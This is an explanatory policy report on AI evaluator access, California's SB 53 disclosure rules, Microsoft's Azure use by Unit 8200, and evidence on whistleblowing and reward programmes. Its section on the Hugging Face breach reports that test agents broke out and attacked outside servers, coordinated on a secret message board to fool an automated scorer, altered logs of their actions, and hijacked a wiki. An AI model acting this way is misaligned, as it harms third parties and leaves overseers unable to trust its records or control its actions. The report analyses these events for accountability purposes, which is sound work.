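In September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman promised evaluators employee-like access. Amodei wanted the evaluators to check safety commitments, report incidents and study how companies train their models. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, by its description, companies pledged to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators".

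The accord's pledge is much weaker than what Amodei and Altman promised. A company could fulfill the pledge with a short project on a few models, as long as the evaluator was independent. OpenAI presents its four agreements as fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz considers this plausible but thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's promise, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention. Transluce likewise describes its own pilot as "not comparable to" employee-like access.

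Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She added that "nobody has access to internal Slack," the messaging tool where staff discuss their work. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak has a grievance as a dismissed employee, but the published terms support his criticism.

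OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details. There are security reasons to start small. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

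By 4 December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The limits might prevent Apollo from finding out whether models could act against users, or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Apollo could say this publicly because it had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as an essential part of the agreement. They allow Apollo to disclose that OpenAI has refused access, but don't force OpenAI to grant it.

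### How independent are the evaluators?

The harshest criticism of METR comes from the newsletter article *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), which concludes that it is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replies that bank supervisors are backed by state power, while Anthropic can ask METR to leave at any time. He also doubts that a group of about 35 people could keep track of a company with thousands of employees.

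Gyges is right that the evaluators lack legal power, and they largely agree. Transluce writes that embedded assessments "cannot supplant other forms of public transparency, accountability, and oversight". METR has in the past denied being an auditor or providing meaningful oversight, so comparing it to bank supervisors credits it with a larger role than it has claimed. Its new funding could pay for more staff but would not give it a right to remain on site at the companies it evaluates.

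The objection about social and financial ties is harder to settle. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts staff from those companies. Gyges thinks an accounting firm with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient's main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the RAND money to reach METR, but admits that he can't prove it.

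METR protects its independence mainly by refusing payment from the companies it assesses, and Transluce accepts none for its OpenAI pilot. Gyges points out that free tokens are still worth money, though an evaluator can hardly test a model without using it. METR's reviews are better evidence of its independence than its funding rules. It called Anthropic's report far from adequate, which a group that wanted to please its friends there would not have done. Friendship could still affect reviews in subtler ways, such as by leading an evaluator to give a company the benefit of the doubt on an ambiguous result. Outsiders would struggle to notice this because so much of the November evidence is redacted.

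Former employees may also still own shares in the company they criticise. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, and OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. No such rule binds a group that publishes forecasts. Kokotajlo kept his vested OpenAI equity in 2024, and if he still has it, a slowdown of the kind he favours could cost him money, which makes his warnings more credible.

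A critic's grievance matters most when readers can't check the critic's claims. Gebru's dispute with Google gives her a motive to criticise the company, but the Data Workers' Inquiry consists of workers' own accounts, which don't depend on her reputation. Anyone can also dispute the reasoning behind Kokotajlo's forecasts. An embedded evaluator with a grudge would be a bigger problem, because few outsiders could check the evidence. Screening evaluators for conflicts of interest is therefore sensible, but OpenAI's right to approve each Transluce employee could also let it exclude people just because it expects them to be critical.

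Only a government could give evaluators powers that a company can't withdraw, as the EU has done with its AI Office and the draft Great American AI Act would do with licensed auditors. Under their current contracts, evaluators who find a catastrophic risk can complain to a board committee or publish what the company doesn't redact, but they can't order anyone to stop. SB 53 would not protect evaluators who broke their confidentiality terms to warn the public.

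## How the aims and uses of AI projects become public

Embedded evaluators can study how a model behaves, but they cannot easily find out which customers use it and for what. To learn what a project is for, who uses it, how risky it is, and what has gone wrong, people outside an AI company have to piece together information from several kinds of document, some of which the company can choose not to publish.

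### Documents and their gaps

Outsiders usually learn a model's purpose from the developer's usage policy, which lists what customers may and may not do, and the system card, which describes the model's abilities, tests and risks. Both reflect the developer's intentions. If a usage policy bans mass surveillance, for example, outsiders can't tell from it whether a customer is doing it anyway.

Government contracts are a better guide to who uses AI than to how they use it. US agencies publish the supplier and value of most contracts, and anyone can request the full text under the Freedom of Information Act. The Defense Department awarded Anthropic a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), but that figure did not show which operations would involve its model Claude. Most federal agencies must also publish a yearly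 inventory of their AI uses. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, so the inventories omit the kind of work that staff most often protest, such as Project Maven.

Shareholder proposals and subpoenas let someone outside the company choose what information to ask it for. Investors in a listed company can propose that it report on a subject and put the request to a vote, but the company can usually ignore the result. A subpoena is legally binding, though the company can ask a court to narrow it.

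| Document | What it can reveal | Compulsory in the US? | Who checks it | What the public may not see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | How a company plans to limit risk | Yes, for large developers under SB 53 | California's Attorney General | Trade secrets and security details |
| System card | Intended uses, test results and risks | SB 53 requires a similar report | California's Attorney General | Trade secrets and security details |
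| Usage policy | Permitted and forbidden uses | Mostly voluntary | The company | What customers actually do |
| Government contract | Customer, price and sometimes purpose | Basic facts, usually | The agency, and courts if someone sues for the text | Classified material and trade secrets |
| Use-case inventory | Which agencies use AI, and why | Yes, for most federal agencies | The agencies and the White House budget office | Military and intelligence uses |
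| Shareholder proposal | Whatever investors ask about | The company rarely has to do what it asks | Shareholders | Whatever the company declines to answer |
| Incident report | What went wrong | Yes, for a few serious kinds | California's Office of Emergency Services | The report itself |
| Subpoenaed documents | Whatever the investigator asks for | Yes | The investigator and, in a dispute, a court | Usually everything, unless a case or hearing follows |

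### What SB 53 requires

Before a large frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report on the model's abilities, limitations and safety assessments, according to the National Law Review. Smaller frontier developers publish a simpler version. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), written for AI company staff, explains that a large developer's safety framework must cover catastrophic risk, work with third parties and the security of model weights.

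SB 53 sets no standard for the quality of these documents. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They can redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

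According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), no official has to approve the documents before publication, and only the Attorney General can enforce the law. Outsiders can still check whether companies keep their promises. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, and the Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation.

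In California, frontier developers report critical safety incidents to the state rather than the public. They have 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Normally every three months, large developers must also send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

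SB 53, as published on Counsel Stack, exempts both kinds of report from California's public-records law. From 2027 the Office will publish a yearly summary of combined, anonymised incidents, so readers may learn that an incident happened but not where.

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) now has an online portal where developers and the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code would protect a product engineer who used it to report a reasonably suspected breach of the law. SB 53 does not protect a safety researcher who warns Cal OES of a danger that breaks no law, so such a warning is better sent to the Attorney General.

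Other governments have set shorter deadlines for their reports, which also go to officials. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice have two days to tell the AI Office about serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

None of these duties would have revealed how Israel's military intelligence was using Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. SB 53 covers developers of frontier models and does not require cloud companies to report what customers store on their servers.

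Early in 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI products had risen nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The military used Microsoft's Azure to transcribe, translate and process intelligence from mass surveillance, according to Fortune's summary. A staff group called No Azure for Apartheid was already campaigning against Microsoft's Israeli contracts. Microsoft had dismissed two of its members in October 2024, hours after they held an unauthorised vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft fires employees who organized vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza*).

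Microsoft reviewed the concerns internally and hired an outside firm to help. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. In May 2025, the company announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. It acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on clouds that other companies supplied (Microsoft, 2025).

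Two months later, 60 investors asked Microsoft to review how it monitored customers who might misuse its AI. Their shares were worth $80 million, a tiny fraction of the company, so they had little power to force a review.

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published far more specific evidence, based on interviews with 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and on internal Microsoft documents obtained by the Guardian. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* describes how Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. The unit aimed to store "a million calls an hour". Three intelligence sources said it had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources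 said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

The documents suggested that Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, equal to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. Microsoft said it had never known that its services were helping to surveil civilians.

Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. The reviewers examined the company's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises customers privacy. On 25 September Brad Smith, the company's president, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company's records supported parts of the Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the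 Netherlands. He thanked the newspaper because some of its sources were outside Microsoft and had information that the company could not access.

Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including certain storage and AI services. It has not disclosed exactly which services it suspended or which remain active, according to the digital rights group Access Now. The ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud. The surveillance probably continued after publicity ended Microsoft's part in the project.

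### Why the first review failed

IHRB, a business and human rights institute, suggests that the first review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least". Some engineers in Israel were former members of Unit 8200 and seemed to understand what the data was for. In May 2026 the head of Microsoft Israel left after an internal investigation. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports a claim that local managers had not been fully open about how the defence ministry used the company's systems. If the claim is true, interviews with those managers were unlikely to establish what that use was.

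The journalists relied on Microsoft insiders and leaked company documents, while the Israeli sources described what the military did with the recordings. An engineer in the Netherlands might have known how much data arrived but not that officers used it to choose targets. IHRB also concludes that outside journalism, rather than staff criticism or whistleblowing, led Microsoft to act, but this separates journalists from whistleblowers too sharply.

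Microsoft dismissed four more protesters in August 2025, during the second review. Two had joined a sit-in at Smith's office and two had taken part in encampments at headquarters, according to The National's *Microsoft fires four workers after protests against its ties to Israel* (2025) and Dawn. Microsoft said they had seriously breached company policies and that the demonstrations had "created significant safety concerns". A month later, it found evidence for some of its critics' allegations. Even if the four were right about the customer, they would not necessarily have a legal claim, since the company can argue that it punished them for how they protested. No public evidence suggests that any of them leaked the documents.

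In November 2025 Microsoft gave staff a new way to question how customers use its technology. An employee opens the company's Integrity Portal, chooses "Trusted Technology Review" as the type of report, and describes the concern, anonymously if they prefer. The Trusted Technology group then follows up and can pass the information to other teams. Microsoft's usual ban on retaliation applies, according to Smith's memo, which GeekWire published in full.

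The channel is for suspected breaches of Microsoft's policies, so it is poorly suited to someone who objects to a contract those policies allow. The memo also sets no deadline for a reply. Still, an engineer who noticed millions of phone recordings would now have an obvious place to report them, and the company would find it harder to say it did not know about them.

Microsoft completed its inquiry in June 2026. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company promises stricter checks before national security contracts, regular reviews of existing ones, and more training. It will also look at how it manages employees with security clearances from foreign governments. This could matter more than the new channel, because the law may forbid an engineer with a clearance from telling headquarters what a military customer is doing. The summary does not mention the change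 of leadership in Israel or explain why the first review missed the evidence.

### Who disclosed the Hugging Face breach

In the Hugging Face case, the victim spoke first. The main disclosures came over six weeks:

- **16 July 2026:** Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into its servers. It had told the police but did not know which model was responsible, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).
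- **21 July:** OpenAI (2026) admitted that its own models had done it during a test of their hacking abilities.
- **28 July:** OpenAI added a short update to its announcement.
- **29 July:** Hugging Face published a far more detailed technical account, as the headline of Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, pointed out.
- **26 August:** OpenAI published a 37-page report. The same day METR and Redwood Research released a 91-page analysis, which OpenAI had invited them to carry out.

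OpenAI's report revealed that the company did not know about the Hugging Face breach while it was happening. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, it found evidence implicating its own agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

OpenAI first said, in July, that the models had broken in to steal the answers to the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) corrected that explanation. The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour, using about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. They found that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. About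 1,200 agents had used a secret message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some had also altered the logs of their own actions.

This matters for safety because a company that thinks its models stole some answers might just hide the answers better. Models that falsify records to avoid detection are a more serious problem.

But the investigators had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident, Mission Local reports. They also studied only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI later tested its improved monitors on a replay of the incident and said they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. That result is encouraging, but it comes from OpenAI itself, and its earlier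 monitoring had failed.

In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Koch and two other advocates for whistleblowers object that OpenAI disclosed the breach only after Hugging Face did. This criticism is weak if OpenAI did not know until 20 July. OpenAI's agents also hijacked a German wiki in May, which is a better example of late disclosure. According to Nolan, the company knew about the hijacking for months, and the public learned of it only when independent researchers revealed it. By early October, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to misbehaviour by its agents, and it has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosure.

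### Why California's reporting law did not apply

A California official told legislators on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. Only the fourth could therefore have applied, and it covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring and so increases catastrophic risk.

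When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody had said publicly whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The evidence of altered logs, published 16 days after the official spoke, makes deception much easier to argue. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool a test's scorer, not the people monitoring them. Someone would also have to show that the incident increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest part. They point out that officials often need a report before they can judge whether an incident meets such conditions.

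OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A wider duty to disclose incidents would help OpenAI's reputation relative to less open competitors, because companies that disclose them voluntarily now attract more criticism than those that say nothing.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

Investigators can ask companies for information they have not made public. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks. By then the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had also opened an investigation into safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Nolan. The FTC can order companies to hand over documents and their executives to testify.

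The FTC can act on AI safety only through its general authority over unfair or deceptive business practices. In the skipped-test example, it would have a good case for deception if the company had told customers that the model had completed eight weeks of testing. If the company had made no such claim, the FTC would probably have to show that the launch was unfair, meaning that it was likely to cause consumers substantial harm that they couldn't reasonably avoid and that the benefits didn't outweigh. That would be hard to show before anyone had been hurt.

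The FTC generally keeps what it collects confidential during an investigation. The public may see some of it if the agency sues or announces a settlement. As of early December 2026, no findings from the inquiry are publicly known.

### What staff can add

The system card could accurately describe every test that ran without mentioning the ones managers cancelled. Nobody has been hurt, so there is no incident to report. Unless the safety framework promised eight weeks of testing, an outsider who read everything the company published would find nothing wrong.

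Together, the researcher and the engineer could fill that gap. They could also make an official inquiry much more effective. An investigator who knew from them about the original test schedule could ask for it by name, rather than requesting "all documents about safety" and getting what might be a million pages.

Staff can also reveal what managers knew. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach had agreed not to examine this, and the public learned from employees' emails that executives had rejected a warning about monitoring. An incident report under SB 53 might not have included the rejected warning, because the law requires little more than the date and a short description of what happened.

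### Where secrecy is justified

Some facts should stay secret for a while. OpenAI's models broke out by exploiting an unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that many other organisations use. OpenAI reported the flaw to the program's maker to get it fixed. Publishing the method first would have helped criminals attack other users.

Cloud companies should protect customers' files, because opening them whenever a newspaper made an accusation would endanger the lawyers, doctors and journalists who use the same service. But a company can learn a lot without reading any files. In the Unit 8200 case, Microsoft's billing records and emails were enough to justify withdrawing services, and the company could name those services without exposing anyone's phone calls.

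Confidential reporting may also make companies more candid with officials. Arnold and Llerena accept this and suggest that some reports could be anonymous. They also want governments to pass information to people who can act on it, and think that public discussion by outside experts improved everyone's understanding of the Hugging Face breach. If reporting quickly would interfere with the repair, they propose that the company first tell officials only that an incident has occurred, then give the details once it has resolved the problem. This would keep the details of an unpatched flaw private, but the company could not choose whether to tell officials about the incident.

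## Evidence on whether whistleblowing works

Economists and lawyers have studied whistleblowing in finance, health care and government for decades, but hardly any of their evidence comes from AI companies. The evidence is fairly good on who exposes wrongdoing and what they lose by doing so, but poor on how much harm a report prevents.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) is the study that deals most directly with AI. Beri and Baker studied people who had spoken up elsewhere to learn what would encourage reports to a government office for AI whistleblowers. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, an American campaign group. The cases span 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries, most often intelligence (20%) and energy (17%). About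 half involved private companies, and 73% took place in the United States.

Beri and Baker typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case. They used interviews, major newspapers and academic articles to fill in 58 fields about the whistleblower, the organisation, the wrongdoing, how the person reported it and why. When the evidence was unclear, they left the field open. Many of their results are therefore ranges, in which the lower figure counts all unclear cases as a no and the upper figure counts them as a yes.

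| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation at fault | At least 90% |
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |
| Had fear of retaliation as a reason not to report | 43–83% |
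| Had doubts that anyone would act as a reason not to report | 40–83% |

The typical whistleblower was in their mid-forties, well educated and in a middle or senior job at a large organisation. Half made their first report internally, but at least 83% eventually reported to someone outside the organisation. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the problem. That may be fast enough for a fraud that goes on for years, but an AI company could train and release a model in less than a year.

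The 27% figure for financial motives is weak evidence on whether rewards work. Only four of the 30 people used a legal process that could have paid them, and only two of those succeeded. The figure also includes people who expected to gain from their own employer, as an auditor might.

### What famous cases leave out

Beri and Baker acknowledge that everyone in their sample managed to expose something, so the study can't show how often whistleblowing succeeds, or which circumstances separate people who report from people who stay silent. They tried to compensate by looking at colleagues who had said nothing, but found too little information to publish the data fields about them.

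If 100 employees report wrongdoing, 10 of them become famous and six of those 10 suffer retaliation, the retaliation rate among the other 90 could still be 5% or 95%. Retaliation can also make a case famous, because an engineer who sues over a dismissal gets more press than one whose manager fixes the problem. The study's retaliation rate may therefore be higher than the rate among all whistleblowers.

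Fame probably also explains why only four sought anonymity, since a newspaper story is easier to tell about a named person. Two of those four later lost their anonymity. Even if the 30 cases were a random sample of all whistleblowers, 17 cases of retaliation would be compatible with a true retaliation rate of about 39% to 73%.

The finding on moral motives has some outside support. Beri and Baker cite a study of 26 people who reported fraud by drug companies. These people stood to earn a share of the money recovered, but the top three motives they gave were integrity, justice and altruism. Half of them also reported stress-related health problems. Whistleblowers have an obvious reason to describe their motives as noble, though, and comparing several accounts of a case reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

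### Who exposes corporate fraud

A better way to measure whistleblowers' contribution is to start with the wrongdoing and work back to whoever exposed it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) did this in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, starting with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004. They kept only American companies with at least $750 million in assets, and removed dismissed cases, small settlements and other suits that probably didn't involve fraud by management. This left 216 alleged frauds. Their searches returned about 800 news articles per case, which they used to identify who first exposed the fraud.

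Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). The media and industry regulators each exposed 13%. Dyck and colleagues think employees do well because they come across the evidence in their normal work, while an outside investigator has to search for it. This advantage should be greater at AI companies, because outsiders can see so little of their unreleased models.

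The 17% may be too low, because an employee could have secretly tipped off a journalist or regulator who then got the credit. The method also counts only whoever first exposed the fraud, so it credits the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal with exposing Enron rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee most people remember. The sample excludes frauds that nobody discovered.

The strongest evidence for cash rewards comes from the same study. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Such suits are more likely in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% elsewhere. The gap remained when Dyck and colleagues allowed for other differences between industries. This comparison is based on few cases, because employees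 exposed only about 37 of the 216 frauds. Successful whistleblowers under the Act received $46.7 million on average.

The researchers found no evidence that the job protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act led more employees to come forward. The law was only about two years old when their data ended, so this is only weak evidence against such protections, but it is a reason to be less hopeful that SB 53 or the AWPA will produce many reports. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% alleged that they lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

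Dyck and colleagues also found that many employees benefited mainly by avoiding legal liability for a fraud they might otherwise have been part of. Few AI workers have that motive. For example, the product engineer in the skipped-test example is unlikely to be prosecuted for helping to launch an undertested model.

### Internal hotlines

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies and found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and serious lawsuits. Companies also faced fewer lawsuits when reports contained more information and managers followed up more often. These findings count against treating a low number of complaints as a good sign, as companies sometimes do. The data came from NAVEX Global, which runs reporting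 systems for over half of the Fortune 500, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*.

Hotlines might prevent lawsuits by letting managers fix problems early. But a well-run company might both encourage complaints and break fewer laws, in which case the hotline would have less effect than it appears to. Fines and lawsuits are also a poor measure of safety at an AI company, because a dangerous decision may lead to neither. The study is still a good reason to publish figures on internal reports, as AIWI wants. If an AI company with thousands of staff said it had received no safety concerns in a year, readers would have reason to suspect that staff don't know about the channel or don't trust it.

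No representative survey of AI staff on this question is publicly known. AIWI's interviews and anonymous survey found some distrust of internal channels, but AIWI did not publish the share of staff who feel this way. The US Merit Systems Protection Board's 1981 survey of randomly chosen civil servants would be a good model for one. An outside organisation could ask a random sample of staff at each company where they would report a skipped safety test and whether they would expect anyone to act on their report.

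### Tips and awards at the SEC

The SEC has the best-documented reward programme. It pays people 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their original information leads to successful enforcement with penalties of more than $1 million. The awards come from a fund financed by lawbreakers' penalties. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), it received about 27,000 tips that year and awarded more than $60 million to 48 people.

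The SEC awarded more than $158 million to 65 people in the year to September 2026, according to Smoak (2026), *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*. That is an average of about $2.4 million each. In 2024 it awarded over $255 million to 47 people, including about $98 million to two of them, according to Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers.

A worker can't count on being paid by such a programme. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reported that the SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first three months of the 2026 financial year, yet by the end of that year the number of awards was well above the previous year's. One whistleblower in 2025 had greatly helped an investigation but received nothing at the time of the award, because the SEC had collected no money from the offenders.

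The awards show that tips helped the SEC win cases, but not how many of those cases it would have won anyway or whether the programme deters fraud.

### What a reward would be worth to an AI researcher

SB 53 and the EU AI Act don't give whistleblowers a share of fines. Suppose both copied the SEC's percentages, and a researcher had to decide whether to report a breach at the cost of $2 million in equity, roughly what Daniel Kokotajlo risked. The calculation makes four assumptions:

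- The company has worldwide revenue of $5 billion a year and pays the maximum fine in full. This is $1 million for one breach of SB 53, or 3% of revenue under the AI Act.
- The researcher will certainly lose all the equity by reporting and keep all of it by staying silent.
- The researcher cares only about the average financial result.
- Tax, legal fees, lost salary, compensation for retaliation and the long wait for an award are left out.

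| | SB 53, one breach | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $150 million |
| Award at 10% | $100,000 | $15 million |
| Award at 30% | $300,000 | $45 million |
| Chance of a 10% award needed to break even | Impossible | 13.3% |
| Chance of a 30% award needed to break even | Impossible | 4.4% |

The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per breach, so even if the researcher were certain to receive 30% of it, they would still lose at least $1.7 million. California would also have to drop the SEC's minimum, which allows awards only when sanctions exceed $1 million. The researcher's 30% share would exceed the lost equity only if the company paid the maximum fine for at least seven separate breaches.

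The EU figures look much better, but they assume the maximum fine, which regulators don't usually impose. If the fine were $15 million, a 10% award would be worth less than the equity, and the researcher would need a 44% chance of a 30% award to break even.

The chance of any award may be small. About 12,000 of the SEC's 27,000 tips in 2025 came from two people. Excluding those, the SEC paid roughly one person for every 310 tips, though this is only a rough guide because awards usually relate to tips from earlier years. At those odds, a possible $45 million award would be worth about $145,000 on average. A researcher with test logs has a much stronger case than most people who write to the SEC, but would need odds about 14 times better than average to break even.

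A reward would do more for someone with no equity. For an outside evaluator on a modest salary, $300,000 could replace several years' pay, provided the law let contractors' staff claim it. California would have to raise its fines considerably before a percentage of one could come close to what a well-paid researcher stands to lose.

### False and opportunistic reports

Critics worry that rewards encourage people to invent or exaggerate wrongdoing. The SEC does receive many useless tips, and two people alone sent more than 14,000 tips in 2024 and about 12,000 in 2025. The SEC can permanently bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five people in 2025. This penalizes frivolous award claims, but officials still have to read the tips.

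Beri and Baker reply that the number of false tips matters less than how many succeed. A company gains less by obeying the law if it might be fined anyway, but it still has good reason to comply if officials reject nearly all false tips. In an earlier version of the fraud study, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) also found that rewards for exposing fraud against the government improved detection without increasing frivolous suits.

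This reply is less convincing for AI. Investigators can compare a false invoice with a bank record, but they might need weeks of testing to reject a false claim that a model is dangerous. An investigation could also delay a launch even if it cleared the company. A sensible AI programme would therefore ask for something officials can check, such as the original test plan, before ordering a company to do anything.

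In a subtler form of opportunism, a worker might let a violation grow because a larger fine would mean a larger award. To discourage this, the SEC can pay less to people who delay without good reason, and it did so in eight cases in 2025. It reduced four more awards because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. It can also pay more to people who used their company's internal channel, which partly answers the worry that rewards will lead staff to bypass it. Beri and Baker point out that a reward must be smaller than the fine, or a company and an employee could arrange a violation and split the profit.

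Money might also weaken people's moral reasons for reporting. Beri and Baker describe the experimental evidence on this as mixed but think the benefits of rewards probably outweigh the drawbacks. The drug-company study suggests that moral and financial motives can coexist, though it can't show how many people kept quiet because they didn't want to look greedy.

### Designing an AI whistleblower office

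Beri and Baker propose a central office that would receive and investigate tips about the whole AI industry. They make ten recommendations:

1. Pay whistleblowers a large percentage of the penalty, as the SEC does.
2. Set penalties high enough to cancel out what a company gains by breaking the law.
3. Forbid retaliation and, ideally, enforce the ban without waiting for a complaint.
4. Offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence.
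5. Accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform.
6. Protect whistleblowers' identities with strong cybersecurity.
7. Give the office enough staff and money to process tips well.
8. Publicise it through press releases and mandatory training.
9. Build trust by showing that it works, for example through endorsements from officials and industry leaders.
10. Offer advice to people who are unsure whether they have grounds to report.

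The 30 cases support some of these measures better than others. Many whistleblowers doubted that anyone would act, which is a good reason to build a competent office and tell people about it. The argument for rewards comes mostly from economic theory, experiments and the SEC's record. Witness protection is relevant to very few people, since only four of the 30 received death threats.

Staffing may be the hardest part. Critics cited by Beri and Baker say the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sort tens of thousands of tips a year. An AI office would probably receive far fewer tips, but it would need people who can judge safety tests, and AI companies pay such people extremely well.

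The advice service would be particularly useful to the product engineer in the skipped-test example, because an adviser could explain what the company had promised and what evidence would show a breach. Advisers should be separate from investigators, so that asking a question doesn't automatically start a case.

Beri and Baker also suggest special visas for foreign whistleblowers and warn that a very generous programme might make companies resist other rules, such as audits. They recommend expanding the programme gradually. Export controls on AI chips would be a good place to start, because smuggling leaves shipping and payment records, and people who know about it may live outside the United States.

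### When the harm is a forecast

The evidence from fraud applies best to AI cases that resemble fraud, such as a broken promise in a published safety framework. Whistleblower rewards could work there if the fines were large enough. They could also work for false statements to investors, which the SEC's programme already covers.

Much less of this evidence applies to warnings like Jacob Coxon's, which concerned where the industry was heading. No study described here measured whether officials can tell a good forecast from a bad one, or whether acting on a forecast prevents harm. Researchers can eventually count the losses from a fraud. But if a warning leads a company to fix a dangerous model before release, there is no harm to count, and the outcome can look the same as it would after a false alarm.

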